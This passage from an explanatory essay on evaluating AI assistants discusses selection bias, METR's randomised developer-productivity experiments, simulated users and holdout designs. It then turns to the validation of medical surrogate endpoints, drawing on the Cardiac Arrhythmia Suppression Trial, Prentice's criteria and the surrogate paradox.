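OTROPE's advantage was less clear on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score replies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its error was 0.103, compared with 0.125 for the doubly robust estimator, but OTROPE's results varied between repetitions by more than that difference. These ratings came from people, unlike the GPT-5 labels in Causal Judge Evaluation.

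The method still needs the untested assistant's replies to overlap with the logged ones in meaning, though not in wording. It also needs the judges' errors to change gradually between neighbouring replies. That is plausible for many requests, but less so where a few words matter a great deal. "I'm sorry I shouted at the funeral" and "I'm sorry you felt I shouted at the funeral" would probably be close in most embeddings, yet the brother might answer only one. Xiang and colleagues restrict the method to single replies and leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

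## Finding users to compare with when everyone uses the assistant

An assistant's logs cover only people who used it, so off-policy evaluation cannot show whether those people would have been better off without an assistant. To find out, an evaluator needs to compare them with people who don't use one, who become harder to find as assistants spread.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. For each person $i$, $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome with the assistant and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome without it. The assistant's effect is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, but nobody observes both outcomes. If the sister uses an assistant to write to her brother in March, she cannot learn $Y_i(0)$ by writing without it in April, because he has already read her March message.

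Comparing users with non-users does not fill the gap. If $D$ is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, the difference between their average outcomes is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on users}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid D=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid D=0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

Suppose people with worse quarrels are more likely to use an assistant to write to an estranged relative. Of those who use it, 40% make up within a year, but only 30% would have done so without it, so it helps them by 10 percentage points. If 50% of those who write unaided make up, comparing the two groups makes the assistant look harmful by 10 points, because a selection bias of −20 points hides the benefit.

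Randomly assigning who gets the assistant, as in an A/B test, removes the bias because the two groups would, on average, have done equally well without the assistant. The comparison gives only an average effect, so an assistant that helped half its users and harmed the other half equally would score zero.

The argument assumes that people accept the group they are randomly assigned to, that one person's assistant does not affect another person's outcome, and that the group without the assistant represents the conditions the evaluator wants to compare with. Wide use of assistants undermines all three assumptions. Software development provides an example, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran much the same experiment twice as AI tools were spreading.

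### Sixteen developers in early 2025

For METR's first experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who worked on large, established open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with their project. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI.

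Flipping the coin for each task meant that every developer worked under both conditions. Developers listed their tasks beforehand, so splitting work into smaller pieces with AI could not inflate the results. When developers could use AI, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour.

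They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a cut of 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. They warned against applying the result to newer models or unfamiliar code.

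Sixteen people is a small group, and the interval comes close to zero. The experiment also measured time, which is a proxy. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably prefer three easier hours to two and a half harder ones. But the experiment revealed the developers' mistake about the time only because they did some tasks without AI.

### Fifty-seven developers, and the tasks they held back

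METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, again with a coin flip for each task, but METR now paid $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
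| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

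The experiment had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. The lower pay probably discouraged people too.

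METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones people expected AI to help most. This is plausible, but it relies on those expectations, and developers' expectations in the first experiment were wrong by about 40 percentage points. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for METR's view. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' predictions may therefore help identify which tasks AI speeds up more, though TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it made the difference larger.

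The missing tasks could change the estimated saving a great deal. Suppose developers held back one task in five, and all tasks count equally. If AI would have saved 12% on the missing tasks, the overall saving is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 7%. If AI would have cut every missing task from 20 hours to two, a 90% saving, the overall saving is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 23%. We can't tell from the recorded data which figure is right. TFD made a rough adjustment for selection and got 20%, but it assumed that half the data was missing, whereas METR thought the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

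METR listed six ways to continue. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that more people comply. It could study records of real AI use, improve its questionnaires, or test what AI agents can do alone. It could give everyone the same task, which would prevent developers from holding tasks back but would be less realistic than having them do their own work. Or it could randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the bias from which tasks developers submit, but it would increase the bias from which developers take part and make the estimate less precise.

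METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median self-reported gain was 3x in speed and, depending on the question, 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. After the first experiment, METR was wary of taking such answers at face value. In July, METR (2026) still described comparing researchers with and without AI as very difficult to do accurately.

METR's latest experiment dropped the group without AI, which gave people much less reason to refuse to take part. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.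 This result shows how much better one model is than the other, but it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

### When one person's assistant affects another

The notation $Y_i(1)$ assumes that a person's outcome depends only on whether she has the assistant herself. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a company gives a random half of them an assistant that improves their applications. Jobs go to 60 of the 100 people with the assistant and 40 of the 100 without it, so the experiment shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But because there are only 100 jobs, 100 people would get jobs whether all 200 had the assistant or none did.

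Something similar may happen inside software companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and estimated that adopting AI coding agents raised code submissions by 23% and lines of code by 30%. They found no significant rise in finished work, and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. One reason was that people had to review the extra code. Reviews took longer, and more submissions needed changes.

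If one of these firms randomly gave agents to half its engineers, the other half might lose time reviewing the extra code. That would slow the comparison group, so the experiment would overstate the agents' benefit. A firm can avoid this by randomising whole teams, and a company that sells an assistant can randomise whole firms or towns. Randomising groups makes the estimate less precise, because there are fewer random assignments. With ten thousand employees in 50 firms, for example, there are only 50.

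### The world without the assistant disappears

Even if people agreed to go without an assistant and did not affect one another, their experience might not show how they would have fared if assistants had never existed. Somebody who gives one up today may be out of practice at working without it, and may have colleagues who expect work at the speed assistants made possible. Comparing her with users would then measure the effect of losing an assistant now.

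People also choose different tasks once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write a document or a piece of code. She does four of each. AI then halves the time for code, so she does four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the value of her day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pieces of code, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, a gain of 41%.

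The figures differ more when the changes are larger. If code took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, the same formulas give gains of 67% on the old workload, 200% on the new one and 124% in value. METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The first experiment gives reason to doubt that people know how much AI helps.

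The research group Epoch AI had the same problem when it used LLM judges to estimate how long engineers would have taken to write their AI-assisted code without AI. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something different, so the estimated time saved is an upper bound on the real figure.

### Better than the last version, or better than nothing

An ordinary A/B test avoids most of these problems, because it asks for less. If $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ are a person's outcomes with two versions of an assistant, then

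$$[Y(B) - Y(0)] - [Y(A) - Y(0)] = Y(B) - Y(A)$$

When the company compares two versions of the assistant, the outcome without any assistant cancels out, so the company does not need to observe it. Users have little reason to refuse either version and often don't notice which one they have. Interference between users can still occur, but it is probably smaller when everyone has some assistant.

For the same reason, an A/B test cannot detect harm that both versions cause equally. If DRAFT and ASK led equally many people to stop talking to their friends about family quarrels, the test would show no difference. A company also cannot find the total benefit by adding up its A/B tests back to the first version. Each test involved the users and habits of its own time, and the sum would still leave out the effect of going from no assistant to the first one.

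The right comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing which version to release mostly needs to know which is better, but a parent, employer or government deciding whether people should use assistants at all needs to know how using one compares with using nothing, or with whatever people would use instead.

### Holdout groups and paid abstention

In a long-term holdout, a company keeps a small random group of users on an old version, or without a new feature, for months. This helps when effects take time to appear. For example, the company could withhold a memory feature from 1% of its users and ask them half a year later about the advice they took. A normal A/B test might end before users knew whether they regretted following the advice.

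Holdouts work less well for the assistant as a whole. People who lose access to ChatGPT can open Claude within a minute, so the holdout would compare the company's product with a rival's without showing whether assistants help people. Users who noticed they were in a holdout might also leave and stop providing data.

To address the refusal problem, researchers can recruit users who agree to give up all assistants for a month for a fixed sum, then randomly choose who abstains now and who abstains later. Both groups should get the same amount, since a difference in payment could itself affect how they feel. Researchers also have to check that people abstain, which is hard when assistants are built into search engines and phones.

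Researchers can also ask each person the smallest payment she would accept to give up the assistant, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least her price, she receives the offer and loses access. Otherwise she keeps the assistant and gets nothing. She gains nothing by exaggerating, because her price affects only whether she takes the offer and not how much she gets. Among people who named the same price, chance alone decides who loses access, so researchers can compare those who lost it with those who kept it.

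METR's survey suggests that paying people to go without AI tools could be expensive. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries, the answers varied enormously, and employers receive much of the tools' value. Respondents also lost nothing by giving a high figure, so METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance of losing access. Even then, the comparison would leave out people who refuse any affordable offer, as METR's second experiment did. A month without the tools would also mostly measure the effect of losing a familiar tool.

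### Randomised encouragement

Researchers can leave everyone free to choose and randomise only a nudge, such as a free subscription or a short lesson. Let $Z$ be 1 for people who get the nudge and 0 for the rest, and let $D$ be 1 for people who use the assistant. The estimated effect is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]}{\mathbb{E}[D \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid Z=0]}$$

Suppose 70% of people who get the nudge use an assistant, compared with 60% of those who don't get it, and 52% of the first group are content with how a personal decision turned out, compared with 50% of the second. The nudge raised use by 10 percentage points and contentment by 2. If it affected contentment only by changing who used the assistant, and discouraged nobody from using it, then the assistant raised contentment by 2/10, or 20 percentage points, among the people the nudge persuaded to use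 it.

Both conditions can fail. A lesson on using the assistant might itself teach people to think more carefully about their decisions. The estimate also applies only to people who were undecided about using the assistant, and committed users may gain more or less.

When nearly everyone already uses an assistant, encouragement can lead very few people to start. If it raised use by 1 point instead of 10, random error in the measured difference in outcomes between the two groups would be multiplied by 100 instead of 10, and the study would need about 100 times as many participants for the same precision. Encouragement is more practical for studying particular ways of using an assistant. For example, researchers could suggest to a random half of users that they let it ask questions before it drafts anything.

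### Staggered release

A company that releases a product to different groups at different times creates a temporary comparison. Evaluators can subtract the change among those who are still waiting from the change among those who already have it:

$$\left(\bar Y^{\text{early}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{early}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar Y^{\text{late}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{late}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

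This removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend they share. Chen and Stratton applied a version of this method to records of about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms chose when to adopt AI, so the researchers had to assume that early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. They argue that legal approval, security checks and pilots take different amounts of time at different firms, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. That is reasonable, but a firm that was about to grow anyway might have hurried its approvals.

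If the company randomizes the order of release, it no longer needs this assumption. The method also captures much of the interference between colleagues, because whole firms or regions can get the product together. But the comparison ends when the last group gets access. In many places people already have access to assistants in general, so a staggered release is now mostly useful for testing new features or new kinds of assistant.

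### Simulated users

A language model that plays the user can be assigned to any condition and can repeat the same conversation with every version of the assistant. But such simulated users can be too cooperative, as the early experiments with clarifying questions showed. In 2026, two groups of researchers measured this problem by having real people make the customer-service requests in τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents in which a language model normally plays the customer.

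*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and shop requests, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people.

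The researchers combined behaviour, success rates and satisfaction ratings into an index on which 100 means a perfect match with people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. Simulated users also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its habits improved, but its total score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

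*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulation overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Simulation matched real users least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an evaluator who relied on it could miss that a version of the assistant served those users badly.

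Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds. This is a sensible way to choose between versions, but the people in their study played customers with assigned goals. Users with their own problems may differ from simulators even more.

Simulators are much less useful for comparing an assistant with no assistant. A model can write a plausible account of the sister's month without an assistant, but researchers would need to follow real people who went without one to find out whether such accounts are accurate.

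## When medicine lets a measurement stand in for the outcome that matters

Even a perfect comparison between people with and without an assistant would measure only the assistant's effect on the chosen proxy. Medical researchers often rely on surrogate endpoints because they make trials shorter and cheaper. In some cases, researchers have checked whether relying on the surrogate led to the right conclusion.

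### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether the drugs prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to find out.

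The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They found one for 1,727 patients, or 75%, and randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

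| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the project, reports that a later trial of moricizine also ended early because too many patients died of cardiac causes in their first two weeks on the drug.

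Every patient in CAST's comparison had already responded to a drug in the trial's first phase, so a failure to suppress the extra beats can't explain the result. A trial that counted only extra beats would have reported a success.

Milder symptoms would not have given a warning either. In the final figures, published in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. But the groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or several other non-fatal events. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had killed people. Some of the excess deaths were not from arrhythmia, since 17 patients on the drugs died of other heart problems, compared with five on placebo.

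### Prentice's criteria

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice asked what a measurement must do to deserve the name of surrogate. Other researchers had asked for a good enough correlation with the true outcome, usually along with a biological reason to expect one. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. If $T$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the true outcome, and $f$ stands for a probability distribution, the definition is

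$$f(S \mid T) = f(S) \iff f(Y \mid T) = f(Y)$$

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged if and only if it leaves the true outcome unchanged.

Researchers cannot check this directly for a trial that has measured only $S$, so Prentice proposed two conditions that they could check with data on both. He wrote them for outcomes such as death that can happen at any time. Let $\lambda_Y(t)$ be the death rate at time $t$ among patients still alive, and let $S(t)$ be the history of the surrogate up to then. The conditions are

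$$\lambda_Y(t; S(t), T) = \lambda_Y(t; S(t)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_Y(t; S(t)) \neq \lambda_Y(t)$$

The first condition requires patients with the same surrogate history to have the same death rate whichever treatment they received, so the surrogate must capture the treatment's full effect on survival. The second condition requires the surrogate to predict death.

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the criteria as four conditions that apply to any kind of outcome:

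1. The treatment affects the true outcome: $f(Y \mid T) \neq f(Y)$.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: $f(S \mid T) \neq f(S)$.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: $f(Y \mid S) \neq f(Y)$.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds nothing: $f(Y \mid S, T) = f(Y \mid S)$.

A strong correlation across patients establishes only the third condition. Extra heartbeats did predict sudden death, but a badly damaged heart might cause both, in which case a drug could remove the extra beats without repairing the damage. The drug might also harm the heart in a way unrelated to extra beats, which would violate the fourth condition.

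The four conditions together are not quite enough when the surrogate has more than two values. Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial example with three surrogate categories, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. The treatment moves 200 of 500 patients out of the middle category, 100 to the lower-risk category and 100 to the higher-risk one. The treatment affects the surrogate and the surrogate predicts the outcome, but 56% of patients have the outcome with or without treatment. Prentice had ruled out such cases by also requiring that the change in the surrogate alter the average risk.

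The fourth condition is also very hard to establish, because it requires showing that an effect is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs use a trial of interferon for an eye disease that gradually destroys sight. The true outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The drug was harmful on both measures.

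| State at six months | Bad outcome at one year, placebo | Bad outcome at one year, interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Lost two lines or more | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

Buyse and Molenberghs count the fourth condition as met because the differences between the two columns are not significant. But in the first row the drug multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 5. That interval is compatible with no separate effect of the drug and also with a large one. A smaller trial would have passed the test even more easily, although it would have given weaker evidence. Another method estimates what share of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, but Buyse and Molenberghs found that it gives a usable answer only when the treatment has an enormous effect on the true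 outcome.

Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid only for a particular comparison between treatments, and later work confirmed this many times. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. A record of how much people smoke could be used to compare two anti-smoking courses, but it would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent lung cancer.

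### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, the treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and a single equation is enough to produce it:

$$Y = 2S - 3T + \text{noise}$$

Here $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and higher values of $S$ and $Y$ are better. Suppose the treatment raises everyone's $S$ by 1. Without the noise, three patients might look like this.

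| Patient | $S$ untreated | $Y$ untreated | $S$ treated | $Y$ treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 7 | 11 |

Within both the treated and untreated groups, each extra unit of $S$ goes with two extra units of $Y$, and if the noise is small, the correlation is almost perfect. But the treatment changes $Y$ by 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so it makes every patient worse off. The term −3$T$ is a direct harm that doesn't pass through the surrogate, and a trial that recorded only $S$ could not detect it.

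The paradox can also occur without any direct harm, if the gains in $S$ go to the wrong people. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats a hypothetical example about drugs for irregular heartbeats. Of the 30% of patients who depend heavily on a normal rhythm, 98% survive with one and none survive without. Of the other 70%, who hardly need one, 99% survive with a normal rhythm and 98% without. Nobody can tell the two types apart. The drug gives most of the second type a normal rhythm but takes it away from some of the first. For 1,000 patients, the example works out as follows.

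| | 300 who need a normal rhythm | 700 who hardly need it | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm, untreated | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Normal rhythm, treated | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Survivors, untreated | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors, treated | 232 | 693 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of people with a normal heart rhythm but kills 49 more people than it saves. A normal rhythm harms nobody here, and the drug affects survival only by changing the rhythm. The averages are misleading because they combine two kinds of patient, who differ in how the drug affects their rhythm and in how much they need a normal one.

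Yin and colleagues derive a test that can sometimes rule this paradox out. It uses the surrogate's average effect on the outcome, the results of an earlier trial's control group, and the surrogate results of the new trial. If the surrogate's effect is above a threshold, the paradox is impossible. In the example, the effect is 0.30, below the threshold of about 0.37, so a researcher who ran the test would know not to rely on the surrogate. But the simplest version assumes that the drug has no direct effect on survival, and a researcher with a new drug will rarely know that. It also requires a trustworthy estimate of the surrogate's effect on the outcome, which a plain correlation doesn't provide.

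Doctors' reactions can also weaken the link. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. If a patient still has cancer at the operation, her doctor may prescribe stronger drugs afterwards. If a new drug clears the cancer in more patients before surgery, the comparison group will have more patients who need the stronger drugs. If those drugs work, the two groups may survive equally long. The surrogate would have accurately measured each patient's condition but overstated the benefit of choosing the new drug.

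CAST is the best-known real case of a misleading surrogate, but there are others. The review *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists hormone therapy after the menopause, which improved blood fats but led to more heart attacks, and fluoride, which made bones denser but led to more fractures. Doctors had a plausible biological argument for both treatments.

### Comparing effects across trials

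One trial gives one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate $S$ and one of its effect on the true outcome $Y$. Researchers need many trials to learn whether the first effect predicts the second. In the meta-analytic approach, they pool the results of separate trials and measure two associations. Individual-level association is how closely $S$ and $Y$ are related across patients, after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level association, or trial-level surrogacy, is how closely the treatment effects on $S$ and $Y$ are related across trials.

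Let $\alpha_i$ be the effect on the surrogate in trial $i$, and $\beta_i$ the effect on the true outcome. Researchers fit a line through the trials:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line explains. An $R^2$ of 1 means the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an $R^2$ of 0 means it doesn't help at all.

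The equation from the paradox shows what this approach adds. Suppose there is a whole family of drugs, which raise $S$ by different amounts but all do the same direct harm of 3. Their effects on $Y$ are then

$$\beta_i = 2\alpha_i - 3$$

All the trials lie exactly on a line, so the trial-level $R^2$ is 1. The surrogate fails Prentice's fourth condition but is still a perfect predictor for this family, provided researchers know the line. A drug that raises $S$ by 1 does harm, and one that raises it by more than 1.5 does good. As Buyse, Saad and colleagues point out, a high trial-level association doesn't prove that the surrogate lies on the causal path to the outcome, but a surrogate only has to predict the outcome.

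In reality the direct harm will differ from drug to drug. Suppose it averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A drug that raises $S$ by 1.6 will then do good on average, but any particular drug of this kind might easily do harm. To be reasonably sure of a benefit, researchers need the lower end of the 95% prediction interval to be above zero:

$$2\alpha - 3 - 1.96 \times 0.5 > 0$$

This holds when $\alpha$ is above about 2. That value is called the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true outcome. The calculation treats the line as known, but with few trials the line is uncertain too, and the threshold is higher. Researchers sometimes use a stricter version, which requires a benefit large enough to matter to patients.

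The threshold is often more useful than $R^2$, because $R^2$ depends on how much the trials differ. If the drugs' effects on $S$ have a standard deviation of 1, the $R^2$ in this example is 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 0.25, the $R^2$ is 0.50, although the relationship between the two effects is the same. A low $R^2$ can therefore mean that the surrogate is poor, or only that the past drugs were too similar to show whether it is good.

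The line is hard to estimate because $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are both estimated with error, and the errors are related since they come from the same patients. If by chance the treated group in one trial was healthier at the start, it will tend to do better on both measures. In an ordinary regression, this would count as evidence for the surrogate. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) recommends models that estimate both effects together and allow for the shared error. It also suggests leaving out one trial at a time and checking whether the others predict its result.

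Buyse, Saad and colleagues compare two surrogate outcomes in breast cancer that look equally good in individual patients. The first is pathological complete response, meaning that drugs given before surgery have cleared the cancer by the time of the operation. The second is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The comparison uses this measure in patients who received drugs after surgery for HER2-positive cancer, a type with high levels of the protein HER2.

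| | Pathological complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome it should predict | Survival without relapse or similar events | Overall survival |
| Trials and patients | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 8 trials, 21,480 patients |
| Individual-level association | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level $R^2$ (95% confidence interval) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

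The hazard ratio of 0.44 means that patients whose cancer had cleared went on to have relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients. This is very useful to a patient who wants to know her prospects. But drugs that cleared more cancers did not reliably prevent more relapses. The most likely explanations are that patients with milder disease do well on both measures, and that doctors treat patients whose cancer has not cleared more aggressively after surgery.

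Critics objected that the first analysis covered only 12 trials, which mixed different types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments. These are good reasons to doubt that the true $R^2$ is as low as 0.03. Some went further and argued that the strong association in individual patients was enough alone. Buyse, Saad and colleagues reject this argument, and the CAST results support them.

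The 0.85 figure for disease-free survival also needs some caution, because the analysis left out one outlying trial and because part of the agreement is automatic, since disease-free survival counts deaths. Still, a reliable surrogate could halve the wait for an answer. In these trials, it took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

### A surrogate that works in one setting can fail in another

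How well a measurement stands in for the outcome depends a lot on the stage of the disease. Buyse, Saad and colleagues list metastasis-free survival, the time until the cancer spreads or the patient dies, as a good surrogate for overall survival in prostate cancer still confined to the prostate area. In advanced disease, they report, tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival (the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies) have failed as surrogates for overall survival in most of the solid tumours assessed. Once a cancer has spread, researchers have to rely on other measures, such as the growth of existing tumours, and patients may receive several further treatments that also affect how long they live.

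A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. Advanced colorectal cancer was once an exception to the pattern above. An analysis of ten trials with 1,744 patients found a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.98 for progression-free survival. These trials took place when only one family of drugs was available to patients whose cancer had progressed. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an $R^2$ of 0.46 (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.68). Buyse, Saad and colleagues attribute the decline to better treatments after progression. If so, the first result was sound when it appeared and stopped holding because treatment improved.

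Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, identify the assumption behind these failures. The meta-analytic approach treats past trials as a random sample from a population of possible trials, and its conclusions hold for new trials from that population. In their example, the population is all the large COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. Stijven and Gilbert admit that the idea of such a population is vague, but the calculation depends on one. If a new vaccine works by a very different mechanism, its trial does not belong to that population, and the old $R^2$ does not apply to it.

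This is a problem because people most want a surrogate when a treatment is new. Bujkiewicz and colleagues discuss nivolumab, a cancer drug that works through the immune system. Analysts estimated its effect on survival using a relationship from trials of interferon, an older drug. They had little choice, since the first drug of its kind has no predecessors. Bujkiewicz and colleagues suggest using statistical models that borrow some information from other drugs while allowing the relationship to differ between them, and asking experts how large the difference might be. The resulting margin of error better reflects the uncertainty, but the experts are still guessing because nobody has followed the new drug for long.

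### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require every surrogate to pass these tests. American law distinguishes two kinds, as quoted by RAPS (2018), a professional society for people who work in regulation. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support traditional approval of a drug. One that is only "reasonably likely" to do so can support accelerated approval, which is for serious conditions without good treatments. The company is then expected to run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

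According to Bujkiewicz and colleagues, the FDA relied on surrogates for about 60% of the new drugs it approved in the last two decades. Since 2018, the FDA has published a table of the surrogates it accepts. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) counts more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group in that table.

Joshua Wallach of Emory University and colleagues checked how much evidence supported the table. They took 37 surrogates for 21 chronic diseases other than cancer and searched for published meta-analyses comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on an outcome patients would notice. They found none for 22 of the 37, or 59% (Craven, 2024, *Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*). For the other 15 they found 54 meta-analyses, covering 109 pairs of a surrogate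 and an outcome. Only 59 of these pairs had a reported $R^2$, and the evidence was strong for just ten.

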